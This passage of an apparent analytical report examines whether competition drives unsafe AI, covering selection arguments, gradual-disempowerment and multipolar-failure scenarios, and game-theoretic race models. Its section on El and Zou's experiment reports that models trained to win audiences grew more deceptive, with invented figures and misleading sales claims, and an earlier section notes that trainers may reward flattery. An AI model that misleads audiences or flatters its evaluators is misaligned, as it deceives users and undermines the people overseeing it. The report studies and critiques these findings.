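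Hendrycks cites the history of game-playing programs and language models as evidence that competition already makes AI less safe. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing and mastered Go with the same method, but nobody could learn its strategy by reading its code. Large language models later had abilities that their developers discovered only after release. At each step, developers gained performance but lost some understanding of their systems, and Hendrycks attributes that loss to competition.

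The history is accurate, but it doesn't show that competition was the cause. A laboratory without rivals would also have preferred a program that could learn Go. Better evidence would be developers who stuck to transparent methods and lost business because of it. Many companies that sold rule-based "expert systems" did fail in the late 1980s, but long before deep learning became a serious rival.

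Hendrycks also has to show that selection would produce selfish systems rather than helpful ones. People bred wolves into dogs over thousands of years, and they likewise choose which AI systems to copy, mostly picking useful and obedient ones. Hendrycks replies that people can only select for what they can see, so a system that only appears useful may spread as well as one that is. If trainers reward the answers they believe to be true, they will sometimes reward a system for agreeing with their mistakes. This is his best argument, but it is more about the limits of human judgement than about rivalry, since a monopolist that couldn't check its systems' answers would reward the same flattery.

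### Selection among states

A government can make companies in its territory obey a common rule, but no higher authority can do the same to governments. Allan Dafoe (2015) argued in *On Technological Determinism* that this limits what societies can do with technology. Historians who look closely at one invention usually find people arguing about it and making choices, but those choices seem to matter less over centuries and continents. Dafoe's explanation, which he called military-economic adaptationism, is that a society can choose to do without a powerful technology, but it then risks losing wars, territory and trade to societies that adopt it.

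Japan illustrates this. For more than two centuries the Tokugawa shoguns kept most foreigners out and let the country's weapons fall behind Europe's. Distance and internal peace made this possible. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a conscript army, railways and modern factories. Its leaders adopted them deliberately, to avoid ending up like China, which had recently lost a war to Britain.

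In *Anarchy as Architect*, MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2024) extended the argument to how states are organised internally. They hold that pressure from rivals can shape a country's institutions as well as its weapons, and that new technology can change which institutions are competitive. An industrial power with a mass army, for example, had good reason to educate its people and keep them reasonably loyal. If machines did most of the work and the fighting, a government that neglected its people might no longer fall behind its rivals.

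But selection among states is usually slow. The Soviet Union kept an inefficient economy for about seventy years, and conquest has rarely eliminated a state since 1945. States today change mainly by copying one another or out of fear, so much of what looks like selection between them is closer to a race.

### Harm without a culprit

The blogger Scott Alexander collected examples from many fields in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), probably the best-known popular essay on the subject. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* traces the name from a god in the Bible, whose worshippers supposedly sacrificed children, through Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl" to Alexander. Alexander argues that a system everybody hates can continue without anyone keeping it going, because each person responds to incentives that everyone else's conduct has created. His examples include arms races, cancer and starving rats,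 although some readers think Moloch is just a name for capitalism.

The rats live on a crowded island, and some spend part of their time making art. One group gives up art to look for food, and fewer of its members die. After enough generations, no rat makes the art that rats once valued, yet the island is as crowded as before and they are no better fed.

Alexander names four things that slow this process in human societies: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and workers, and coordination. A coffee grower in Ethiopia has to pay enough to attract pickers and must produce coffee that Americans will drink. But a coffee-picking robot would remove the need to attract pickers, and the grower could use a pesticide that makes customers ill and still please them if it didn't change the taste. Alexander fears that technology will keep weakening such restraints.

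Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander is too pessimistic, and that much of the problem goes away if people are, say, 95% selfish instead of completely selfish. That might help where people are trapped by fear of each other, as in Alexander's example of an imaginary country whose citizens give themselves electric shocks because the others would kill anyone who refused. A little mutual trust could free them all at once. Less selfishness would not help the rats much, because if 5% of them went on making art, that 5% would still leave fewer offspring. Kindness slows selection only if it changes who prospers, as when customers pay extra for coffee from growers who treat their pickers well.

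Andrew Critch (2021), an AI researcher, carried the idea to its extreme in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He tells stories in which AI leads to human extinction, although no single person or machine causes it. In one, companies hand more and more of their management to AI because automated companies work faster. These companies trade mainly with one another and eventually can supply themselves without human workers. They keep growing and use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

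Critch calls what drives such stories a robust agent-agnostic process, one "not particularly sensitive to which agents carry out which parts of the process". If one automated company stopped, another would take over its customers. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the concept, explained that it directs attention to roles and to the structure of the market, including monopolies, unions and the likelihood of regulatory capture. Critics of corporate power also study these subjects, and a process that continues whichever firms take part may still depend a great deal on who owns them.

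Pressure to be efficient doesn't explain why the companies in Critch's story would spend their wealth on things that no human wants. An automated company could compete as hard as any other and still pay its profits to shareholders, who would want farmland and clean water. For the outcome Critch describes, people must also lose their influence over what the companies produce.

### Gradual disempowerment

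Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, try to explain how people could lose that influence without a rebellion by machines or a sudden jump in what AI can do. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
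3. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people, and those who go on relying on people lose ground to those who don't.
4. As the need for people falls, both kinds of influence weaken. AI also gets better at earning whatever rewards the systems already offer for harmful conduct.
5. Economic power can buy political and cultural power, and the reverse, so a loss of influence in one system spreads to the others.
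6. People end up unable to command resources or affect decisions, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, which most of them earn because companies need their work. If AI did the work, wages would shrink, and so would the share of production aimed at ordinary buyers. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a mild outcome, in which people live well on investments or public payments but no longer steer the economy, from a severe one, in which people can't outbid AI companies for land and energy.

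States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that ruins its taxpayers loses its own revenue. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate what happens when this need weakens with rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. AI could provide a government with both revenue and obedient security forces.

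A less familiar argument concerns culture. Until now, ideas that harm their believers have been limited because communities that took them too far tended to fail, and the ideas declined with them. If AI systems can write, recommend and repeat ideas to one another, an idea could keep spreading after ruining the people who held it. A small early case is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and other companies' models could later reproduce the persona with little prompting.

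Kulveit and colleagues argue that even a healthy state could weaken its ties to its people by rescuing them from an unhealthy economy. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, citizens can still buy things, but they now rely on the government for money while it no longer needs their taxes.

The argument relies heavily on its second step, the claim that people have influence largely because others need their work. Two cases are hard to reconcile with this claim. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many politicians are afraid to offend them, and Norway stayed democratic after it became rich from oil. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, and that Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. Both answers seem reasonable, but they suggest that institutions can outlast the economic need for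 them, perhaps for a long time.

Not all the pressures in the paper come from rivals. Rulers may like automated officials because machines don't build up their own followings or refuse orders on grounds of conscience, which would appeal even to a dictator with no foreign enemies. Employers must pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, but they face few equivalent costs for AI. Governments created that difference and could remove it. Like critics of corporate power, Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI companies to spend their growing wealth on influencing policy and public opinion. They differ from those critics mainly over whether owners would eventually lose control along with everyone else.

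### Training AI to win customers

Most of these arguments rest on analogy and history. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested experimentally whether AI models that learn to win over an audience also learn to mislead it. They had two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real Amazon products, campaign speeches for real candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each prompt included an instruction to stay faithful to the source.

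The model wrote two versions of each text, and another model, playing 20 different people, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the first model on the version that most of the audience preferred. A second method, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict what the audience members thought of both versions. The trained model then competed against the untrained version on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories. A separate AI judge looked for misleading claims in the sales texts and for figures that weren't in the source in the political and news texts.

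The table gives the results for text feedback. A gain of 5.9 means the trained model won 55.9% of its contests, where 50% would be a tie.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate | Texts flagged before | Texts flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misleading claims | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales: misleading claims | Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections: invented figures | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
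| Elections: invented figures | Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media: invented figures | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media: invented figures | Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. In another example, a trained model reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article gave the toll as at least 78. Populist language also became more common in the speeches of both models, and posts that encouraged dangerous or illegal acts became slightly more common on social media. El and Zou counted each kind of harm separately for each model and found an increase in nine cases out of ten. The exception was Llama on social media, which won more often but invented fewer figures.

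Some of the percentage increases are small in absolute terms. Qwen's misleading sales claims rose by about 40%, which is roughly four more pitches in a thousand, and its sales barely improved. The best-known figures are also easy to misread, because the paper's abstract combines results from different runs. Its 6.3% gain in sales and 14% rise in deception come from different training methods, and its election figures come from different models. One Language Log reader complained of "spurious precision" after seeing a 7.5% boost in engagement listed beside a 188.6% rise in disinformation.

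El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by short biographies. Misleading sales claims and populist language increased again. The rate of invented election figures did not change on average, and dangerous encouragement fell slightly. When El and Zou showed real people pairs of sales pitches, they chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. The models had therefore learned something that persuades people, though this test can't show that the misleading claims persuaded them.

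The experiment is a good example of selection. The two versions of a text provide the variation, the audience chooses between them, and training retains the one it chose. Deception increased even though the instructions called for accuracy, so a developer can get a more deceptive model without asking for one. El and Zou conclude that market competition can turn into a race to the bottom.

However, their design can't separate the effect of competition from the effect of wanting to sell. During training, the same model wrote both competing texts, much as a company might test two drafts of its own advertisement. A monopolist could use the same method to sell more. To isolate the effect of rivalry, researchers would have to train one group of models on the choices of customers who either buy a single product or keep their money, and another on the choices of customers who pick between competing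 sellers' products. If the second group became more deceptive while trying equally hard to sell, rivalry would be the cause. If both groups became equally deceptive, the pursuit of sales would explain the result, as critics of profit-seeking would expect.

The simulated customers also never received the watch case. Real buyers might return it, leave a bad review or avoid the seller in future, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users could punish false claims like this. Repeat business might make honesty more profitable for a familiar brand, but it would probably have much less effect on a seller who can reopen under another name.

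### Dominant firms have slack

A critic may doubt that selection affects the companies building the most capable AI models very much, because they are among the richest in the world or have backing from such companies. A firm with 90% of a market and customers who find it hard to leave can afford to check its products. Hendrycks tells an optimistic story in which one trustworthy laboratory discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that nobody else bothers to compete. He considers this very unlikely, partly because he expects many different systems to exist at once.

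Another of his examples, the history of web browsers, shows what a firm may do with slack. Microsoft used its monopoly to put Internet Explorer in front of almost every computer user. The browser became slow, unstable and insecure, and people gradually moved to others, especially Google's Chrome. Microsoft's current browser uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. Competition eventually removed a bad product, but Microsoft's dominance had protected it for many years. A firm with slack may invest in safety or become neglectful, and the selection argument does little to predict which.

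The small number of leading developers also makes selection less reliable. Chance can remove a useful gene from a small herd. Similarly, with five or six frontier developers, a lawsuit or a chip shortage may affect which ones succeed more than a modest advantage from careless testing does. Selection should work better on the thousands of apps and millions of advertisements made with these developers' models. It can also operate inside a dominant firm, where managers compete for budgets and promotion. For example, the Uber engineers who switched off the emergency brake were partly trying to save their unit.

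### People design AI on purpose

The economist Edith Penrose replied to Alchian and others in *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* (1952). She objected that comparisons with evolution hide the deliberate decisions of the people who run companies. Animals can't redesign themselves to suit a new climate, but managers can change a firm's plans when they expect trouble. The same objection applies to AI, which engineers design, test and correct.

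An equation by the scientist George Price, which Hendrycks cites to show that Darwin's reasoning extends beyond biology, helps to compare selection with deliberate change. It splits the change in a practice's share of the market, Δp, into two parts:

Δp = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

Here z is 1 for careless business and 0 for careful business, w is the factor by which the business grows, and w̄ is the average of w. The first part measures how much carelessness spreads because careless business grows faster, and the second measures the effect of companies changing their conduct. In the first quarter of the slow tutor example, faster growth adds about 0.26 percentage points to the careless share. If one-twentieth of the careless business reforms that quarter, perhaps after a scandal, this removes about 0.51 points, and the careless share falls. In the fast example, growth adds 2.1 points and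 the same rate of reform removes only 0.6, so the careless share rises.

Penrose's objection is therefore good when the competitive advantage is small. When it is large, people have to reform much faster to keep up, and those who reform give up more. The equation holds for any population, so it can't show that selection will be the stronger force in AI. That depends on numbers nobody has yet measured well.

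### The law sets the growth rates

Careless companies grow faster only under some rules. Suppose a fine lowers the growth of the careless tutor companies from 8% a quarter to 4%, while the careful ones still grow 5%. Selection would then spread the careful practice, but slowly. The careless companies' share would take another 78 quarters to fall from 10% to 5%. A ban that inspectors enforced would work at once. Critics of corporate power can fairly say that whoever writes the rules decides which practices the market selects.

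A company can also write such a rule for its own customers. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job as unsafe. It accepted the sales and social media tasks, so misleading advertisements could still spread.

Alexander answers that lawmakers face selection too. Politicians need campaign donations, and countries and regions compete to attract business by offering low taxes and light regulation. Dafoe similarly argues that a country that restrained AI might lose ground to one that didn't.

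The strength of this reply depends on how much regulation slows growth. Imagine two economies of equal size, one growing 3% a year and the other, because of its safety rules, 2.9%. After fifty years the less regulated economy is only about 5% larger, which would hardly force the other to abandon its rules. But if AI let the less regulated economy grow 15% a year while the other grew 5%, it would be twice as large in under eight years. Governments therefore have considerable freedom to regulate AI while its effect on growth remains modest, but may have much less if the technology becomes as powerful as its developers hope.

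## What models of AI races show

The tutoring companies in the previous section could change their market without thinking about one another, but managers in a race hurry because they expect their rivals to hurry. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of such races to work out how much danger sensible managers would accept and when they would slow down.

A small example shows most of the logic. Three firms each own a third of an industry worth 300 billion dollars, and a disaster would destroy all of it. Each firm can speed up its research, but doing so adds one percentage point to the risk of disaster. That raises the industry's expected loss by 3 billion dollars, but the firm counts only its own third, 1 billion. If hurrying would win it customers worth 2 billion from the other two, it gains 1 billion overall, so it hurries. The others do the same for the same reason.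 Their gains and losses of customers then cancel out, the risk is three points higher, and each firm's expected loss has risen by 3 billion.

Each firm had two motives that a single owner of the industry would not have. It ignored the risk to its rivals, an externality, and it wanted customers it could get only from them.

### Safety as a handicap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that many later ones build on. Each of n teams has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If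 e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Say that no team knows anyone's skill, even its own, and that all have chosen the same s. Each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises that chance by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than watching another team win, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now riskier by ε, so it loses ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

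se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. The table gives results from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for μ = 1, where a team can make up for the largest possible skill gap by dropping all its precautions.

| Risk of disaster | Nobody knows any team's skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% |
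| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

Knowing about rivals' progress can make a race more dangerous. A leading team that knows it is only slightly ahead will cut safety until the second team no longer finds it worthwhile to compete. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that information about rivals can raise or lower risk, since countries may learn that they are close or far apart.

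Extra teams don't always add risk either. If each team knows only its own skill, only the less skilled teams take risks, and they rarely win when there are many teams. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from about 2% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend mergers in most situations, but even in this simple model, whether that advice holds depends on what the teams know.

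### Racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending more on speed improves a firm's chance of being first but leaves less for safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it comes.

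They also identify a critical market size, below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI and above which they expect to lose but race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the university's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

A hypothetical example shows how joining a dangerous race can be rational. Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, a catastrophe is worth −200 to every firm, and the risk of catastrophe is 40%. Even a firm certain to win would expect 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, which is worse than the 0 each firm would get if nobody raced. But a firm that stays out while two others race still faces the catastrophe, and expects −80. If it joins them and has a one in three chance of winning, it expects 0.6 × 100/3 − 80 = −60. Joining is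 still better if the firm's entry raises the risk to 45%, because it then expects about −72.

The argument depends on the other two firms racing regardless. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to caution, so a firm that can do this might be better off doing it. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms, some of those resources go to safety and can lower the risk.

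*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses methods from finance and reaches a similar result. It describes a "suicide region", a set of conditions in which firms invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose money. Its main assumption is that the winner gets a large prize and later arrivals get very little. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is about rival countries, disputes that kind of assumption. It argues that the benefits of winning may be smaller than people think, and that a country that races makes its opponent more likely to race too.

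### When both firms would rather wait

In the testing example at the start of the report, firm A would cut testing even if it were certain that B would not. More recent models include cases where trust does matter, because each firm would like to stop if the other does too.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Only new development is dangerous, and a firm that stops can keep selling what it already has. Each firm weighs how much further work would raise its future profits against the chance that the work will end them. Suppose the monthly risk of disaster starts at zero and rises by 0.1 percentage points every month. If an extra month of work raises the profits of a firm level with its rival by 3%, the firm will want to stop at month 30, provided that the rival does too. A monopolist has fewer customers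 left to win, so an extra month might raise its profits by only 1%, in which case it would stop at month 10.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that the more advanced firm will stop between these two dates if each firm can see at once when the other stops. It won't go past month 30, because it knows that if it stops then, its rival will see this and stop too. If detection is slow, or if each firm strongly suspects that the other would never stop, the two can go on racing until disaster strikes. But faster detection can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

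In a later model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change how fast they develop AI at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, while the firms can move at any speed up to 1, which is faster than g. There is no risk until a firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, after which a disaster could end both firms' profits. Pacing means deliberately slowing development so that safety work and institutions can catch up. In this model, firms that pace stay level with safety knowledge.

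A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. Whether the firms race depends on how the risk compares with two cutoffs:

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

The factor 1 − g is the additional progress a firm makes by racing. If both firms race, each gains from its own additional progress and loses from the other's, so profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than if both pace. When the risk is lower than this difference, both firms do better by racing than by pacing, and they can't sustain an agreement to pace. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth. When the risk is higher than (1 − g)α, a firm does better by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does.

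For example, suppose α is 0.4 a year, β is 0.3 a year, and safety advances half as fast as the firms can. If the risk is constant once a firm is ahead of safety, the cutoffs are 5% and 20% a year.

| Yearly risk when ahead of safety | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | The firms race |
| 5% to 20% | They race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 20% | They can sustain pacing, but not a permanent race |

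If safety advanced at three-quarters of the firms' top speed, the cutoffs would fall to 2.5% and 10%, so firms would pace at lower levels of risk. Between the cutoffs, two industries with the same owners, rivals and payoffs could behave quite differently because managers in one of them trust each other. Neither ownership nor the presence of a rival would explain that difference.

Secrecy makes trust harder to maintain. A firm can develop a model internally and release it months later, and its rival doesn't know how far it has got until then. If the delay is L, a firm that breaks a pacing arrangement can build up a lead of (1 − g)L before anyone notices. Fudenberg and Koh derive a formula for the longest delay at which pacing still holds. With the numbers above, a yearly risk of 10% and firms that discount future profits by 15% a year, that delay is about three years and four months. If the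 risk is 6%, it is about eight months.

This seems to contradict the finding that ignorance is safest because the two models make different assumptions about how competitors can use information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety once, so they can only learn how close the race is. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see, and each paces itself partly because it can check that the other is doing the same.

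*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two states that can either pause or race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all economically useful thinking. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the governments think the harm from a catastrophe would far outweigh the benefit of winning, both pause. If they think the harm would be small, both race, especially when neither is ahead. Between these extremes, in some cases each would pause if it trusted the other, and in others the leader pauses but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

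Their claim that a pause is becoming more likely therefore depends on what governments believe. Much of the evidence they give consists of open letters from experts and opinion polls, which are not direct evidence of what the American and Chinese governments believe. (Two of the authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.)

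### How much of the hurry comes from the prize?

The three firms in the opening example hurried because they wanted each other's customers and ignored the risk they posed to each other. Gan (2026) quantifies both factors in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In his model, three frontier developers go through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each firm devotes a fixed 5% of its computing to safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making models more capable and serving customers. More capable models are more dangerous, but the danger at each level of capability falls as safety knowledge builds up. A catastrophe at any firm would destroy the business of all three.

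The firms also compete for a commercial prize. A one-year lead multiplies a firm's odds of beating a given rival by about 2.5. A firm a year ahead of two others would have a 55% chance of winning, compared with one-third if all three were level.

Gan then works out how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a firm accepts it:

1. The firm loses r, the monthly discount rate, because its profits arrive later.
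2. It also becomes less likely to win the prize. With N firms level, this costs it κ(N − 1)π/N, where κ measures how much a month's lead helps and π is the prize's share of the industry's value.
3. If all the firms delayed, the total hazard would fall by V. A delay by one firm removes only its own part, V/N.

The firm accepts the delay if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

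Under a common rule, all the firms wait together. No firm's odds of winning change and the hazard falls by the full V, so the firms accept the delay if V ≥ r. With Gan's values, racing firms accept the delay only if V is at least 3 × 0.25% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. Under the common rule, V only has to be at least 0.25%, which is 1/33 of that.

| | Computing spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
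|---|---|---|---|
| Firms race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each firm counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(The 37 months come from putting a research share of 3.1% into Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

The contest's share of the hurry depends on which motive Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap to the common rule. If he first makes firms count all the hazard they add, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two motives multiply each other. A firm that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times as much weight to every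 advantage of speed, including a better chance at the prize.

The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calls them illustrative, so none of these figures is a prediction. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls from 65% to 44%, and the other motive has the larger share.

Gan's way of choosing κ also favours the contest as an explanation. Gan assumes that racing firms spend half their computing on capability research, then chooses κ so that the firms in the model do the same. Discounting and the neglected hazard explain 0.75 of the 8.3 points, and Gan attributes the rest to the contest. If real firms hurry for some other reason, perhaps because their managers don't believe in the danger, this procedure will still attribute their haste to the contest. Gan reports that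 no value of κ works if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. This is probably because firms would then spend at least half their computing on capability research even without a contest.

The common rule is also drastic, since it almost stops capability research. But it affects timing less than this suggests, because computing power keeps growing and a slower firm has more of it at each stage. Cutting the research share from 50% to 25% extends the takeoff period only from 18 months to about 22. A rule that could delay the end of the period by at most a year would still leave a 47% probability of catastrophe.

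When one firm adopts the common rule alone, its two rivals reduce their research only from 50% to 35% of their computing. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as when the rule binds all three firms. Rivals respond to restraint, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found, but far too little for one firm's restraint to replace a shared rule.

Firms speed up when they feel safer, which offsets part of the benefit of devoting more computing to safety. If every firm devotes 25% of its computing to safety instead of 5%, capability research rises from 50% to 75% and the probability of catastrophe falls only to about 54%. Gan therefore doesn't expect the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not speed, to slow the race.

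Gan's results also depend heavily on the number of firms. Two racing firms use 11% of their computing for capability research and face a 53% probability of catastrophe. With four firms, the share rises to 95%, the most the model allows, and the probability rises to 81%. These calculations assume that adding a firm doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given research share. If each new firm instead adds its own hazard, the firms may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan tried.

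### If every firm published at once

Gan finds one other arrangement that slows firms as much as a common rule does. Under it, every firm would publish all its findings about capabilities immediately, so that they all worked from the same frontier.

Publication removes the contest because a firm's discovery brings its rivals forward by as much as itself, so each of the three keeps a one-third chance of the prize. It also offsets each firm's neglect of the hazard to others. When research is secret, a firm that speeds up gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier but adds only a third of the industry's hazard. When all three share one frontier, a firm's effort makes up a third of the total, so it brings its own arrival forward by only a third as much and still adds a third of the hazard. The ratio of benefit to hazard is then the same for the firm as for the industry, so the firm makes the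 same choice as under a common rule. Average capability research falls to 0.06% of computing.

Actual publication would be less complete than the model assumes. A firm that published three months late would have a three-month lead, so some of the race would remain. It could also keep its best research private, and foreign firms could read what it published. The model also leaves out people who might use published findings to do harm.

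Open publication in this sense goes much further than releasing a model's weights. It would also leave ownership unchanged, with the same three firms, investors and computers. If firms slowed down under such an arrangement, rivalry would explain their earlier hurry better than private ownership would. But no industry has tried it, and the firms in the model slow down only because Gan assumes that they race for certain reasons and then removes those reasons.

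### What the models take as given

These models show that firms can take extreme risks without being malicious or stupid, which supports the competitive-selection account. But the models all take the prize, the players and the costs as given, so they don't address the critics' question of who set the payoffs.

The size of the prize makes a large difference. Gan assumes it is half of the industry's value. If it is a quarter and everything else stays the same, firms spend about 8% of their computing on capability research instead of 50%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. Halving the advantage of being early has nearly the same effect. Governments and companies make the arrangements that affect both. Taxes, patents and antitrust law determine how much a winner can keep, and how easily customers can switch partly determines how much an early lead helps.

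Investors affect the race through the discount rate. Gan uses 3% a year, but investors in risky young companies usually want far higher returns. At 12% a year, or 1% a month, discounting and the neglected hazard would account for 3 of the 8.3 points instead of 0.75, and the contest would account for less. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that impatience makes racing more likely. Impatient owners could be one of the causes in the political-economy account, although their impatience might itself come from a fear that rivals will get there first.

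The number of firms is another input. With their model, Bueno de Mesquita and Gan can calculate what happens when a market has four developers instead of three, but not explain why it has three. AI Now's explanation begins with the chips, cloud contracts and investors that help determine that number.

Most of these models include no payoff for people outside the industry. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to pace if they took account of society's losses. Gan says his common rule, which maximises the firms' joint profits, is not a social optimum. The 6% probability of catastrophe that remains under this rule is the risk the firms would choose together.

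In the opening example, suppose that a disaster would also cost everyone else 30 trillion dollars. One percentage point of risk then costs outsiders an expected 300 billion dollars and a firm's two rivals 2 billion. A firm that competes with those rivals ignores both losses. If the three merged, the new owner would take account of the 2 billion but still ignore the 300 billion.

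## Accounts that combine competition and capital

The models of AI races assume that firms pursue profit. Karl Marx tried to explain why they do, and he also thought that competition forces owners to pursue it when they might prefer to behave differently. Writers who follow him treat the two accounts as descriptions of one process, in which investors demand a return and competition imposes that demand on every firm.

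### Marx on the mill owners

In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx described British factories that wore out their workers, many of them children, and replaced them with others from the countryside. He compared the owners to speculators who know that a crash must come and hope it will ruin somebody else. But he attributed their conduct to competition rather than to their characters, writing that competition confronts them with "external coercive laws having power over every individual capitalist". A mill owner who sent the children home early would get less cloth from the same machines and lose customers to an owner who kept children working longer.

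Some owners made the same argument. In 1863, twenty-six pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood's, petitioned for a law on children's hours because they believed manufacturers could not limit those hours by agreement. Between 1802 and 1833, Parliament had passed five labour laws without voting any money to enforce them. The Factory Act of 1833 began to limit younger children in textile mills to eight hours a day, and manufacturers who obeyed it complained about the "immoral competition" of those who broke it.

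Rivalry explains these complaints well, but manufacturers also fought the Act as a group. According to Marx, they frightened the government in 1835 into proposing to lower the age limit from 13 to 12, and gave up only when the House of Commons refused. If rivalry had been their only problem, they should have welcomed a rule that bound every British mill. Their opposition suggests that many of them earned more when every mill made children work long hours, as the firms do in the version of the testing table with 3.5 in the last cell. Fear of foreign mills, which the Act did not bind, may also explain some of their opposition.

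Marx had already considered what competition can't explain in the *Grundrisse*, a manuscript from 1857 and 1858. Adam Smith thought that profits fall as capital grows because more capitalists compete. David Ricardo replied that competition can even out profits between trades but can't lower the average. Marx concluded that competition "executes the inner laws of capital" but "does not invent them", and that anyone who explains those laws simply as results of competition admits they don't understand them.

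This is consistent with *Capital*, where Marx meant that the laws come from outside the individual firm. A firm's rivals put pressure on it because their own investors also want a return. Likewise, rivalry between two AI developers can explain why both hurry, but not why the winner is the one with the most revenue rather than the one with the fewest accidents.

Marx's answer to the second question begins with what capitalists want. In another notebook of the *Grundrisse*, he quotes Thomas Chalmers, a clergyman and economist, on a merchant who wants his £20,000 to become £24,000 within a year, even if money has lost so much value that the larger sum buys no more than the smaller one did. Unlike a person's desire for bread, the merchant's desire for money has no limit. In *Competition*, Palermo (2017) uses a passage from *Capital* to explain how rivalry makes this pursuit of growth necessary,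 because a capitalist has to keep expanding his capital just to preserve it.

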